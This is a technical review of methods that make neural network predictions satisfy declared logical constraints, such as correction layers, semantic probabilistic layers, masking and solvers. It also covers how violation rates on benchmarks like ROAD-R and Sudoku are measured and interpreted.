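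Correcting labels in order could leave a later label with no allowed value. Suppose the order is works_for, location, organisation, and the rules are that works_for requires organisation and that nothing is both a location and an organisation. If the layer accepted works_for and location, organisation would have to be both true and false. The software prevents this during compilation through resolution, which combines the two rules about organisation into a new one, "if works_for then not location". Suppose Seattle scores 0.8 for works_for, 0.8 for location and 0.4 for organisation. The new rule lowers location to 0.2, and organisation then rises to 0.8. The result satisfies the rules but labels a city as an organisation, whereas the solver dropped works_for in the same case.

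Layers for numerical outputs follow the same principle. Suppose a generator of patient records produces a maximum haemoglobin value of 12 and a minimum of 14. If the layer sets the maximum first, it then lowers the minimum to 12, and if it sets the minimum first, it then raises the maximum to 14. *Beyond the convexity assumption* (2025) extends such layers to conditions joined by "or", such as a dose being either 0 or at least 5. The layer then changes an output of 4 to 5 and an output of 1 to 0. The paper suggests ordering the features based on which ones the user would rather change.

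The CASPER layer of Konathala and colleagues handles variables with more than two values, such as a phrase type that is person, organisation or location. It works through the variables in order, keeping the value the network predicts if the values already set allow it and correcting it otherwise. The number of sequential steps per variable grows logarithmically with the number of clauses.

### Training through the layer

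A developer can attach such a layer to a finished model, but Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz argue that the network should train with it, which requires a different loss. For example, the network might give works_for 0.3 and organisation 0.1 for a sentence that mentions Associated Press but describes no employment. The layer raises organisation to 0.3. The ordinary loss, computed after the layer, is −ln(1 − 0.3) − ln 0.3, and both terms now depend on works_for.

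| | works_for | organisation |
|---|---|---|
| True label | no | yes |
| Score before the layer | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Derivative of the ordinary loss | −1.9 | 0 |
| Derivative of the adapted loss | +1.4 | −10 |

Training moves each score in the direction opposite to its derivative, so the ordinary loss raises works_for, which is false, and leaves organisation unchanged. Raising works_for is the easiest way to raise the corrected score for organisation. The adapted loss takes a true label's corrected score only from labels that are also true. The loss for organisation then becomes −ln 0.1, so training lowers works_for and raises organisation.

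The problem gets worse in deep hierarchies. Suppose a label implies ten others, and an input has those ten but not the first. If the first label scores higher than the other ten, the layer copies its score to all of them. The ordinary loss then raises the false label's score unless it is above 10/11, or about 0.91. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz prove that for hierarchies of this kind the adapted loss never pushes a label's score in the wrong direction.

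The layer also changes what the network learns. In a small experiment, points in a square belong to class A if they lie in either of two rectangles, and to its subclass A1 if they lie in the first. When the first rectangle was inside the second, the network learned A as a whole and never used the A1 score to predict it. When the rectangles were apart, it used the A1 score to predict A for every point in the first rectangle. When they partly overlapped, it did so for 85% of those points. A network trained this way may never learn to predict some labels without the layer, so its scores can be badly wrong if a developer later removes it.

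For larger tasks, Stoian and colleagues collected results from several papers on the layers now in PiShield:

| Task | Measure | Without layer | With layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions of genes, 8 datasets | area under the precision-recall curve | 0.225 | 0.241 |
| Driving videos (ROAD-R), 243 requirements | mean average precision per frame | 0.288 | 0.303 |
| Synthetic tables, 5 datasets and 5 types of generator | F1 of models trained on the tables | 0.430 | 0.458 |

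The driving result comes from the CCN+ paper, which reports that the framework outperformed both ordinary networks and the best existing methods in tests on 19 datasets. CCN(h) had similar success on 38 datasets. Stoian and colleagues call the improvements in the table major, although each is only 5% to 7% of the original score. Any improvement is still welcome, because a developer might expect a guarantee to reduce accuracy. In all three cases the network was trained with the layer, so the figures don't show the effect of adding one to a finished model. The first two measures assess how well the scores rank the examples, which is weak evidence of how often the final labels are right.

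### Removing inadmissible combinations

Ahmed, Teso and colleagues introduced semantic probabilistic layers in 2022. These layers work with the probabilities of whole combinations of labels. Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, give the formula as

p(y | x) = q(y | x) · c(y) / Z, with Z = Σ q(y | x) · c(y)

q is the network's probability for the combination y given the input x. In the simplest case, c is 1 if y satisfies the constraint and 0 if it doesn't, and the sum runs over all combinations. The layer then sets the probability of every combination that violates the constraint to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1. In the running example, Z is 0.488, the same satisfaction probability that semantic loss uses.

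| works_for | person | organisation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 0.288 | 0.590 |
| no | yes | no | 0.108 | 0.221 |
| no | yes | yes | 0.072 | 0.148 |
| no | no | no | 0.012 | 0.025 |
| no | no | yes | 0.008 | 0.016 |
| the three inadmissible combinations | | | 0.512 | 0 |

The system returns the most probable combination, in which all three labels are true. For a given network with independent outputs, this is always the same as the integer program's answer, because dividing by Z doesn't change the ranking. The layer also gives that answer a probability. If the network's probabilities are accurate, the all-true answer is wrong 41% of the time, so an application might reasonably send this sentence to a person.

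The guarantee requires choosing a whole combination of labels together. Applying a threshold to each label separately could still violate the constraint, as it did in the alarm example.

Like CCN+, the layer takes part in training. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the layer gives to the true labels. If all three labels are true, this is −ln(0.288/0.488), or about 0.53. Without the layer it would be −ln 0.288 = 1.245. The difference, 0.717, is exactly the semantic loss, so the layer subtracts the penalty that semantic loss would add. Learning to avoid inadmissible combinations doesn't lower the network's loss, because the layer removes them anyway.

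| Push on the score when all three labels are true | works_for | person | organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | +0.20 | +0.10 | +0.60 |
| Training through the layer | +0.41 | +0.04 | +0.25 |

With the layer, training concentrates on works_for, because accepting works_for determines the other two labels. It adjusts the organisation score less, even though that score is the worst, because the constraint already supplies much of the missing evidence.

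The layer uses a compiled circuit like those in DeepProbLog to compute Z without listing every combination. Replacing the circuit's additions with maximums gives the most probable combination.

### Masking words in generated text

Language models write text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. Software can enforce a format by masking, which sets the probability of every disallowed token to zero before the model chooses the next one. For example, if a program has defined only the variable x, a check can exclude all other variable names. Masking guarantees the format only if every partial text that passes the check still has an allowed continuation. It can also distort the probabilities. Suppose a model generates the three employment labels in order. It chooses "yes" for works_for with probability 0.8, and the mask then forces "yes" for the other two. The all-true answer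 has a probability of 0.8, compared with 0.59 under a semantic probabilistic layer, because the mask doesn't lower the probability of the first "yes" to account for the low score for organisation.

*Constraint-Aware Training* (Kim, 2026) computes the training loss after masking, so that the model doesn't have to learn what the mask will exclude. Suppose a model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the first is correct and the mask excludes the third. The ordinary loss is −ln 0.3 = 1.204. After masking, the first token has a probability of 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. Kim's method thus removes the 0.511 penalty for giving probability to the excluded token. Kim tested this on an artificial programming language in which 12 of 61 variable names were available at any point. With the mask in training, the loss came within 0.0004 of the lowest possible value when the model passed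 only 11 numbers to its output layer. With ordinary training, it stayed more than 0.05 above the minimum even with 64 numbers. The ordinarily trained model also did worse when Kim applied the mask to both models at test time. These results come from small models and synthetic text. A model trained this way also depends on its mask, since it hasn't been trained to avoid the excluded tokens.

### Limits of hard enforcement

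If the constraints contradict each other, no combination of outputs satisfies them all. The integer program then has no solution, and a semantic probabilistic layer divides by zero because Z is 0. Bortolotti and colleagues excluded contradictory puzzles from their benchmark for this reason. If a training penalty were used instead, it would stay above zero, but the model would still produce an answer.

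If the constraints concern only the labels, a developer can check for contradictions once, before training. This is harder when the constraints also depend on the input, because the developer has to show that every possible input leaves at least one admissible labelling. Suppose a company's staff register fixes certain works_for labels, and a list of place names prevents the names on it from being labelled as organisations. Most sentences can satisfy both rules. But if the register lists Washington as working for Seattle, meaning the city government, and Seattle is also on the list of place names, a sentence that mentions both has no admissible labelling. Buleshnyi and colleagues run this check with Z3, a solver for logic and arithmetic. When they generated tight constraints on inputs and outputs at random, none passed.

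A search at prediction time can treat such facts about the input as fixed values and solve a new problem for each sentence. But the software compiles layers and circuits before any input arrives, so they have to cover every combination of facts. Their standard versions avoid this issue by accepting only constraints on the outputs.

The solver is flexible but can be slow. For a sentence with ten phrases, the employment constraint alone needs 200 variables and 360 inequalities. Modern solvers usually handle a problem this size quickly, but the time varies between inputs and can grow exponentially in the worst case. A self-driving car can't wait for the solver to finish an unusually hard frame. If the solver runs out of time, it may return an admissible answer that isn't the most probable one, or no answer at all.

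With a layer or a circuit, most of the computation happens before deployment. Resolution can combine ten rules that raise a label with ten that lower it into as many as 100 new rules, and the same can happen again at the next label. In Buleshnyi and colleagues' tests with ten numerical outputs, compiling the layer from *Beyond the convexity assumption* timed out once there were more than two clauses per output. Exact repair by a solver handled every setting and was more accurate than both that layer and CCN+. Circuits can also grow too large, and Bortolotti and colleagues had to discard constraints for that reason.

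None of these methods can correct for a wrong constraint. If the true labels violate the declared constraint, the system can't return them, however high a probability the network assigns them.

Constraints that link several inputs are even harder to enforce. A developer might require that a person has the same employer in every document, or that a traffic light never changes from green to red without yellow. A layer that corrects each document or video frame separately can't enforce these constraints. DomiKnowS can if all the linked items reach the solver together, as with the WIQA questions about the same paragraph. But video arrives one frame at a time, and the car may already have acted on one frame before a later frame conflicts with it.

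## How often do trained systems break their declared constraints?

Systems with hard enforcement never break their declared constraints. For systems with only a training penalty, or with no constraint handling at all, the only way to find the violation rate is to run them and count the violations. The result depends heavily on what is counted.

If a model makes 1,000 predictions under 243 constraints and every prediction breaks exactly one constraint, all the predictions are inadmissible, so the violation rate per prediction is 100%. The rate per check is only 0.4%, because 1,000 of the 243,000 checks fail. The per-prediction rate is the share of predictions that need repair before an application can use them. The per-check rate is useful for comparing two models under the same constraints, but it is hard to interpret alone, because adding another 243 constraints that never fail would halve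 it without changing the model.

### What goes into the count

The decoding threshold affects both rates. In the running example, the outputs are 0.8, 0.9 and 0.4. A threshold of 0.5 accepts the first two labels, which violates the constraint. There is no violation at 0.3, which accepts all three labels, or at 0.85, which accepts only person.

Raising the threshold can only remove labels, so its effect on violations depends on the constraint. It can resolve a conflict between "red" and "green" but never create one. For a constraint that requires at least one of several labels, raising the threshold can only add violations. For an implication such as the employment constraint, it can add or remove them.

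Implications that hold only because their premise is false also lower the violation rate. If a model predicts works_for for two of the 90 pairs in a ten-phrase sentence and gets an argument type wrong in one, the rate per check is 1.1%, but half of its works_for predictions violate the constraint. It is more useful to divide the failures by the number of pairs for which the model predicted the premise, and to report that number too. Roth and Yih's rates of 5% to 25% were high partly because they counted only correctly labelled relations.

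A violation rate also counts small and large violations equally. If a system generates a patient record with a maximum haemoglobin value of 12 and a minimum of 12.1, the record counts the same as one with a minimum of 14. Buleshnyi and colleagues therefore also measure the distance to the nearest admissible output, which is 0.1 for the first record and 2 for the second. For yes-or-no labels, the equivalent is the number of labels that must change to satisfy the constraints. If the true answer is admissible, this distance cannot exceed the distance to the true answer, but one can rise while the other falls. In artificial tasks with numerical outputs, tighter constraints reduced the network's average error but increased its distance from the nearest admissible output.

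In *Machine Learning with Requirements*, Giunchiglia and colleagues trained models on UK Biobank data to predict a person's risk of developing diabetes within one year, two years and so on up to ten. The risk can't fall as the period gets longer. For logistic regression and random forests, about 20% of patients had predictions that broke this rule at least once. For neural networks and XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, the figure was over 99%. But these figures include any patient whose predicted risk falls at any of the nine steps, even by a hundredth of a percentage point, so the rate doesn't measure how many of these predictions would mislead a doctor. It doesn't measure accuracy either. The random forest had the fewest violations but was the worst at distinguishing people who would develop diabetes within five years from those who wouldn't.

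### The ROAD-R measurement

The most striking violation rate in this field comes from *ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022), which added 243 constraints to a set of annotated driving videos. A model labels each box drawn around something in a frame, choosing among 41 labels: 10 kinds of agent, such as a car or a traffic light; 19 actions, including traffic light colours; and 12 locations. Of the constraints, 214 make two labels mutually exclusive. Another 27 are implications, for example that anything crossing the road is a pedestrian or a cyclist. The last two require every box to have an agent label, and every agent except a traffic light to have a location label.

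Giunchiglia and colleagues kept only constraints that every human annotation in the dataset satisfies, so perfect predictions would violate none of them. They dropped the rule that nothing can move both towards and away from the car, because some annotations violated it. The remaining constraints allow about 5 million of the 2.2 trillion possible label combinations, or about one in 440,000.

Six video models trained without the constraints were tested at thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. At the best threshold, 0.1, more than 90% of predictions broke at least one of the 243 constraints, and the share reached 99% at 0.9. Most predictions broke about two constraints, or 0.8% of the total. The more accurate models did not break fewer constraints. RCGRU, which scored highest on the main accuracy measure, broke more than C2D, which scored lowest.

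It is natural to read this as a finding that the models contradict themselves nine times out of ten, but the constraints allow another explanation. They imply the following counts:

| Labels accepted for a box | Constraints broken | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | no agent, no location |
| car | 2 | no location, no action |
| car, moving away | 1 | no location |
| car, moving away, outgoing lane | 0 | |
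| traffic light | 0 | |
| traffic light, red, green | 1 | two colours |
| all 41 | 214 | every exclusion |

A box with no labels above the threshold breaks two constraints. A car's box can be admissible only if at least three labels are above the threshold, so a model will often break the constraints just by scoring labels too low.

The share of inadmissible predictions rose with the threshold. It should have fallen if conflicts between labels were the main problem, so the increase must come from labels that dropped below the threshold. Blank boxes, which have no label above the threshold, would also produce the observed two broken constraints per prediction. Object detectors of this kind propose many boxes, most of which contain nothing of interest and get low scores for every label. If the count included those boxes, they probably account for most of the headline figure. The published rates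 cover all the constraints together, so they don't show the exact share, but Giunchiglia and colleagues show examples of boxes without an agent from all six models at a threshold of 0.5.

The distinction matters because a car's software can discard a blank box, but a light labeled both red and green gives it conflicting instructions. A blank box around a real pedestrian is still a serious error, though of another kind. All six models also labeled some lights both red and green, but probably in far fewer than 90% of their predictions. A separate violation rate for each type of constraint would have shown how often this happened.

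In October 2026, Bortolotti and colleagues published a set of 18 tasks that included an adapted version of ROAD-R. Without any constraint handling, 35% of their network's predictions were inadmissible at a threshold of 0.5. The task and the network both differ from those of 2022, so the drop from over 90% doesn't measure progress, but it does suggest that the original figure depended heavily on the set-up.

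### Penalty and repair on ROAD-R

Giunchiglia and colleagues also tested a training penalty and a repair step, first separately and then together. They tried three fuzzy-logic versions of the penalty, and the table gives results for the Łukasiewicz version. One type of repair changed as few labels as possible. Another weighted each change by how well the model usually predicts that label and how confident it was in that case. The score is a standard detection measure out of 100, averaged over the six models.

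| | Average score | Models that improved | Inadmissible predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 29.57 | | over 90% |
| Penalty | 30.25 | 4 of 6 | no significant reduction |
| Repair with fewest changes | 29.30 | 0 of 6 | none |
| Weighted repair | 29.64 | 5 of 6 | none |
| Penalty and weighted repair | 30.35 | 5 of 6 | none |

The penalty raised accuracy but hardly affected the violations it was supposed to reduce. Part of the reason may be that Łukasiewicz logic can give a violated "or" a penalty of zero. For example, if a box is required to have an agent, ten agent labels with a score of 0.1 each bring the penalty to zero. This can't be the whole explanation, because the other two fuzzy logics didn't significantly reduce violations either.

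Repair removed every violation and barely changed accuracy. The solver took about a millisecond at most. Changing as few labels as possible lowered every model's score, probably because it turns every blank box into a traffic light. That label satisfies both broken constraints with one change, while any other agent would also need an action and a location. Giunchiglia and colleagues gave each changed label a score only 0.001 past the threshold, so these false traffic lights rank below confident detections, which probably limits the loss in score.

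The reported results for each model use the best of three penalty weights and the best of nine thresholds, which exaggerates the small gains. It is still clear that nearly all the accuracy improvement came from the penalty and that the guarantee came entirely from the repair.

### Penalties and solvers on nine tasks

In 2023, Rajaby Faghihi and colleagues compared two training penalties, the primal-dual method and the sampling loss, with integer programming at prediction time. They used GLUECons, a set of nine tasks that includes classifying digits, extracting employment relations and solving Sudoku. They defined the violation rate as the ratio of violated constraints to all predicted outputs.

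Without constraints, the violation rate was 7.17% for single digits, where the ten classes are mutually exclusive, and 1.17% for entities and relations in news sentences. It was lowest, at 0.22%, in a task about beliefs, where a model judges facts about 91 kinds of thing. About 4,000 implications link these facts, such as that being a bird implies being able to fly.

On the belief task, the primal-dual method reduced the rate to 0.16% and the sampling loss reduced it to 0.01%. Integer programming always gives 0%. The nonzero rates may be this small because the denominator is large. If each implication is counted once for each kind of thing, a rate of 0.22% means about nine contradictions per kind, and a rate of 0.01% still leaves up to four in ten kinds with contradictions.

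The sampling loss generally reduced violations more than the primal-dual method did. Both penalties made models more consistent, even in some cases where accuracy hardly improved or fell slightly. Integer programming alone gave higher accuracy than the penalties on most tasks. It did worse on learning digits from their sums, because the solver depends on the network's probabilities. If the network has not learned to tell digits apart, the solver picks an almost arbitrary pair with the right sum.

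Combining the two approaches often worked best. On the belief task, the baseline F1 score was 94.90. The primal-dual method alone added 0.94 points, integer programming alone added 0.21, and the two together added 2.68, more than twice the sum of the separate gains. Rajaby Faghihi and colleagues suggest that a penalty improves the individual predictions and so gives the solver better inputs, but they don't treat this explanation as settled.

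### How far semantic loss gets

Bortolotti and colleagues provide the widest recent test of a penalty. They trained the same kind of network on 18 tasks, with and without semantic loss, and measured the share of test predictions that satisfied every constraint. They also trained a version with a semantic probabilistic layer, which always returns an admissible prediction. Here are six of the tasks, with the correct constraints in each case:

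| Task | Admissible, no constraints | Admissible, semantic loss | F1, no constraints | F1, semantic loss | F1, layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi preferences | 6% | 88% | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Sudoku | 11% | 23% | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Kand-Logic (patterns of shapes) | 19% | 21% | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| CIFAR-100 (small pictures) | 63% | 70% | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| ROAD-R, adapted | 65% | 81% | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
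| Warcraft (paths on a map) | 86% | 91% | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.87 |

With the correct constraints, semantic loss never made a network less consistent, but it rarely made one fully consistent. On Kand-Logic, 79% of predictions still broke a constraint after training with semantic loss. Bortolotti and colleagues gave semantic loss the same weight in every task, so tuning that weight might improve some of these results.

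Violations can be common even when most individual labels are correct. The Sudoku network with semantic loss got 93% of its labels right, yet only 23% of its grids were admissible. A single wrong label is often enough to break a constraint. If twenty independent labels each have a 93% chance of being correct, the chance that all of them are correct is only 23%. A developer who sees only per-label accuracy could easily miss the problem.

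On the sushi task, by contrast, the share of admissible predictions rose from 6% to 88%, but F1 rose only from 0.16 to 0.18, and precision fell from 0.34 to 0.19. The network learned which answers were allowed without getting much better at choosing the right one. Across all the tasks, semantic loss barely changed the average F1 score, so its main benefit here was consistency with the constraints.

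The layer's effect on F1 varied by task. It improved F1 considerably on sushi preferences and Warcraft, and raised it from 0.71 to 0.98 on a digit multiplication task, but on CIFAR-100 F1 fell from 0.52 to 0.35. Because the guarantee can come with lower accuracy, developers should compare accuracy with and without the layer on their own task.

### Models that learn the constraints from examples

A network may also satisfy constraints that nobody gave it, because the training labels satisfy them. Ordinary networks learn this badly when they predict each label separately. Buleshnyi, Polova and colleagues (2025), in *Constraint-aware Learning of Probabilistic Sequential Models for Multi-Label Classification*, tested a model that predicts labels one after another, with each prediction depending on the earlier ones. For the employment example, with w, p and o standing for works_for, person and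 organisation, its probability for a combination is

P(w, p, o) = P(w) · P(p | w) · P(o | w, p)

An ordinary network gives organisation(Associated Press) a probability of 0.4 regardless of its prediction for works_for. The sequential model predicts works_for first. If every employer in the training data is an organisation, it can learn to give organisation a probability close to 1 after predicting "yes" for works_for. Trying every combination of labels would take too long, so the software keeps the four most probable partial labellings at each step, without referring to any declared constraint.

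The tests covered 11 datasets with between 6 and 174 labels. On seven of them, an ordinary network broke constraints in at most 0.1% of its predictions. On the other four, it did so in 10% to 20%, and the sequential model reduced this to zero or nearly zero. On a set of songs with 174 labels, however, the sequential model increased violations from zero to 3.6%. The ordinary network broke no constraints on that dataset but didn't label a single song completely correctly, so a perfect violation rate doesn't mean the predictions are accurate.

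The sequential model was also more accurate. It beat both the ordinary network and the network with the CCN(h) layer on eight of the 11 datasets. On one dataset, it got every label right for 36.5% of the inputs, compared with 20.9% for the ordinary network and 22.2% for the network with the layer. Two datasets were too hard or too easy to separate the methods. On the remaining one, a medical dataset, the network with the layer got 53.8% right and the sequential model 51.5%. Adding a solver that blocked inadmissible partial labellings guaranteed that the sequential model complied, but hardly ever changed its accuracy.

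These constraints were often very simple. In 2026, Buleshnyi and colleagues repeated the comparison on harder constraints with NeSySy, a program that generates artificial tasks. It draws random three-literal clauses, such as "label 3, or not label 7, or label 12", over 15 yes-or-no labels. A randomly trained network then assigns labels to random inputs, and a solver repairs any labels that break a clause. More clauses per label make the constraint tighter. The table shows the gain in accuracy over an ordinary network, in percentage points. A prediction counts as accurate only if all 15 labels are right.

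| Clauses per label | Inadmissible, ordinary network | Inadmissible, sequential model | Gain, CCN+ layer | Gain, solver repair | Gain, sequential model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.5% | 1.1% | +1.0 | +3.9 | +7.5 |
| 3 | 8.7% | 0.4% | 0.0 | +2.9 | +6.2 |
| 4 | 4.0% | 0.0% | −1.6 | +1.6 | +3.1 |

The sequential model, which was never given the clauses, was the most accurate at every level and had almost no violations. Solver repair always helped. The CCN+ layer made little difference, and its loss in the last row is barely larger than the standard error of 1.3. The contrast was sharper with numerical outputs. At two clauses per output, the layer from *Beyond the convexity assumption* increased the average error by about 38%, while solver repair reduced it by about 3%.

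One reason not to generalise too far from these results is that the generated data contained few distinct combinations of labels. With two clauses per label, 3,000 samples included only about 75 combinations, and with four clauses only about 15. A sequential model can satisfy the constraints by learning to reproduce combinations it has seen, which is much easier than learning 30 or 60 clauses. This would work less well on a task where most test inputs have a combination that never occurs in training.

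Second, the test favours solver repair. NeSySy created many of the true labels by changing as few labels as possible until they satisfied the clauses, and the solver repaired the network's predictions in the same way. On ROAD-R, where people chose the labels, this kind of repair lowered the accuracy of all six models. The CCN+ layer had to correct labels in a fixed order, and the random clauses gave no basis for choosing a sensible one. It did much better in its developers' tests on real datasets. The NeSySy results are therefore good evidence that a layer can reduce accuracy, but weak evidence that solver repair is usually better.

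### When constraints improved accuracy

Constraints should help most when training data are scarce, because they supply information that the examples don't. In NeSySy's tests this was broadly true of solver repair. These are its results at two clauses per label, again in percentage points over an ordinary network:

| Training examples | CCN+ layer | Solver repair | Sequential model |
|---|---|---|---|
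| 80 | +0.8 | +5.3 | +8.4 |
| 400 | 0.0 | +6.1 | +9.4 |
| 4,000 | −0.6 | +2.9 | +6.1 |
| 8,000 | −0.9 | +2.4 | +4.8 |
| 16,000 | −1.3 | +1.7 | +3.9 |

The gain from repair fell by about two thirds as the number of examples rose from 80 to 16,000. The sequential model, which had no declared constraints, gained more than repair did at every size. Its lead is uncertain at 80 examples, where the model's standard error was 3.4 points, but fairly clear from 400 onward. A better model of how labels depend on one another can therefore save as much data as a written constraint, at least when few combinations of labels occur.

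Rajaby Faghihi and colleagues found that, with little data, the GLUECons tasks gained most from constraints that added outside knowledge, as in the news sentences, or described a fixed structure, such as how labels may follow one another when marking names in text. Constraints that only linked a model's answers to one another helped less, because a small dataset contains fewer linked questions. They still helped in judging whether one sentence follows from another, where integer programming improved accuracy by about 7 points with a tenth of the data, and adding the primal-dual method raised the gain to over 10.

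A penalty can also use unlabelled inputs, which would save even more annotation, but this is risky. In the 2025 study, Buleshnyi and colleagues hid some of the training labels and used a penalty that lowered the probability of inadmissible labellings among the model's five best guesses. On the medical dataset, the penalty raised accuracy by 5.4 points when half the labels were hidden, but lowered it by 3.3 points when 30% were hidden and by 12.4 points when 95% were hidden. On a gene dataset, it lowered accuracy by 70.5 points when 90% were hidden. Such a penalty makes bad answers less probable without identifying a good one, so it needs a network that already makes reasonable guesses. Xu and colleagues' success with 100 labelled digits involved only the much easier exactly-one constraint.

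The safer method in that study had the model label the unlabelled inputs, kept only the labellings that the constraints allowed, and trained the model on them. This lowered accuracy by at most 4.4 points and raised it by at most 1.8. Neither method reliably improved predictions.

How much solver repair and the sequential model help also depends on how tight the constraints are. In NeSySy's tasks with yes-or-no labels, both helped most at about two clauses per label, where the ordinary network was least accurate. Looser constraints rule out few answers, so there is less to correct. Very tight ones leave only a few possible answers, which an ordinary network can learn without help.

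Buleshnyi and colleagues found the same pattern when they used NeSySy to test DeepProbLog. Each training input comes with only a yes or no, indicating whether its hidden labels satisfy a formula. DeepProbLog computes this answer from its network's predictions of the hidden labels, while a plain network with the same architecture predicts the answer directly. DeepProbLog did better when the formula was moderately tight, and the two performed about equally when it was very loose or very tight. When a deeper network generated the hidden labels, the plain network got worse and DeepProbLog was largely unaffected.

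DeepProbLog's advantage was greatest with small networks. With 30,000 examples, adding layers to both systems narrowed the gap until the plain network performed about as well as DeepProbLog. With enough capacity and data, a network could apparently learn the formula's effect on the answer without being given the formula.

Experiments with language models support the same conclusion. In GLUECons, a simple model with constraints enforced by integer programming sometimes beat a stronger model without them, both on the news sentences and on WIQA's questions about cause and effect. The stronger models had more pre-training on text, so the constraints seem to have made up for some of the missing pre-training. Much larger models may therefore gain less accuracy from the same constraints. A developer who uses one may still want hard enforcement, because a model that has learned a constraint from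 examples can break it on a new input.

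## Will the constraint hold on inputs that nobody tested?

A violation rate measured on a test set applies only to inputs that resemble the test set. If a system labels 1,000 randomly chosen news sentences without breaking the employment constraint, a developer can be 95% confident that it would break the constraint in fewer than about 0.3% of such sentences. That figure doesn't apply to legal contracts, and it doesn't identify the sentences on which the system would fail.

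A check at prediction time determines whether each output satisfies the constraint, even if the input is unlike anything in the test set. A proof shows before deployment that no input in a defined set can produce a violation.

| Method | Guarantee for new inputs |
|---|---|
| Training penalty | none |
| Rule that computes the answer | the answer agrees with the reported symbols, if the software decodes the symbols first |
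| Hard enforcement | every prediction satisfies every constraint on the outputs |
| Check on each output | the software detects every violation, but needs a way to deal with it |
| Formal verification | no violation anywhere in the set of inputs that the proof covers |

Hard enforcement needs no separate proof for each network, because the output layer can return only admissible combinations, whatever numbers the network supplies. This reasoning fails for constraints that mention the input, such as "if the picture shows a stop sign, the car decelerates". An output layer can enforce "if the network detects a stop sign, the car decelerates", but it has no access to the picture, so it does nothing when the network misses the sign. A check on one prediction also can't establish that a tiny change to a picture never changes the predicted label, because that requires comparing the predictions for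 many pictures.

### Sudoku with fewer clues

Kong and colleagues argue that a system should include a symbolic solver or checker when people can write down the hard constraints, checking a solution takes little computation compared with finding one, and violations have serious consequences. Their main evidence is the Sudoku test in which SATNet's score fell from 98.3% to 3.2% when the puzzles had fewer given digits. The best neural solver in their comparison, AKOrN, whose artificial neurons behave like coupled oscillators, solved 89.5% of the harder puzzles. It makes 4,096 attempts at each puzzle from random starting points and keeps the one with the lowest "energy", a measure of how well the oscillators have settled.

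The rules are the same with 17 clues as with 40, so changing the number of clues is a clean test of whether a network has learned to apply them. *SATNet* (2019) rearranged the cells instead, and took the network's 98.3% success rate as a sign that it truly learns the rules. But rearranging the cells doesn't change the number of clues, so this test couldn't reveal the weakness.

SATNet and AKOrN learned from solved puzzles without being given the rules, so their failures are only indirect evidence about declared constraints. Enforcing declared Sudoku rules at prediction time avoids these failures. A network trained with a penalty for breaking the rules is more like SATNet, since nothing enforces them after training, and it would count as "purely neural" under Kong and colleagues' definition. But none of Kong and colleagues' Sudoku figures come from a network trained on declared rules. Bortolotti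 and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They trained a Sudoku network with semantic loss, and only 23% of its grids were admissible, even without a change in difficulty.

### Has a neural solver met the challenge?

Kong and colleagues say that a purely neural system would refute their position if its violation rate were below 1% on a preregistered benchmark that differs from its training data. The system must not call a solver or constraint checker at prediction time, and its architecture must not enforce the constraints. They claim that such systems break constraints in more than 10% of cases under these conditions, and that more computation can't remove the remaining violations.

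The 10% figure is already out of date. In *C-voting*, Kubo, Kamiya and colleagues (2026) kept the AKOrN model and changed only how they selected from its 4,096 attempts, taking the one with the highest average confidence. In *Reasoning with Neural Cellular Automata*, Etcheverry, Miotti and colleagues (2026) made 2,048 attempts per puzzle with a grid of identical small networks, each connected only to its neighbours. *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (2026) reports a still higher score, but its training puzzles had as few clues as its test puzzles.

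In *Lattice Deduction Transformers*, Davis, Haller and colleagues (2026) trained a network that eliminates candidate digits step by step, guesses when it gets stuck, and gives no answer if it runs out of time. They tested it on "snowflake" puzzles made of hexagons, using larger puzzles than those in training.

| System | Training puzzles | Test puzzles | Solved | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AKOrN, lowest energy | 31–42 clues | 17–34 clues | 89.5% | 10.5% |
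| AKOrN, highest confidence | 31–42 clues | 17–34 clues | 94.4% | 5.6% |
| Neural cellular automaton | at least 31 clues | 17–34 clues | 98.5% | 1.5% |
| Circular predictive coding | 17–34 clues | 17–34 clues | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| Lattice deduction | 6–8 hexagons | 9–10 hexagons | 99.4% | 0.2% |
| Lattice deduction | 4–6 hexagons | 7–10 hexagons | 77.2% | 15.8% |

None of these systems meets every condition. The cellular automaton narrowly misses the 1% limit. Lattice deduction is below it in one test, but that test was not preregistered, and a larger change in puzzle size raised the share of wrong answers to 15.8%. Whether lattice deduction is purely neural is also debatable. Davis and colleagues call it neuro-symbolic because it combines a neural network with a representation that constraint solvers use to track partial information, although the network itself has to learn to recognise conflicts.

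These results also suggest that the failures came partly from too little search. Etcheverry and colleagues report that AKOrN solves 51.7% of the harder puzzles in a single attempt. Repeated attempts would probably help much less if the network had not learned most of the rules.

Kong and colleagues also cite language-model scores from 2025, which are out of date. Frontier language models that Davis and colleagues tested in 2026 solved 44% to 68% of the puzzles in Sudoku-Extreme, a particularly hard collection, and 96% to 100% of the snowflake puzzles.

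Their better argument would apply even to a system that met the 1% criterion. A user can't tell from an accuracy of 99.9% whether a particular solution is the one in a thousand that is wrong. Davis and colleagues' system gave only 4 wrong answers in 1.27 million attempts at Sudoku-Extreme, but they stress that they measured this reliability and did not prove it. When they trained the system for twice as long, wrong answers rose to 282.

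Kong and colleagues' theoretical argument is weaker. They cite a result that, for any computable function, a network approximating it will be wrong on some inputs. Such a general result can't show that a particular network breaks a particular constraint, and verification software has proved that some small networks always satisfy a given constraint.

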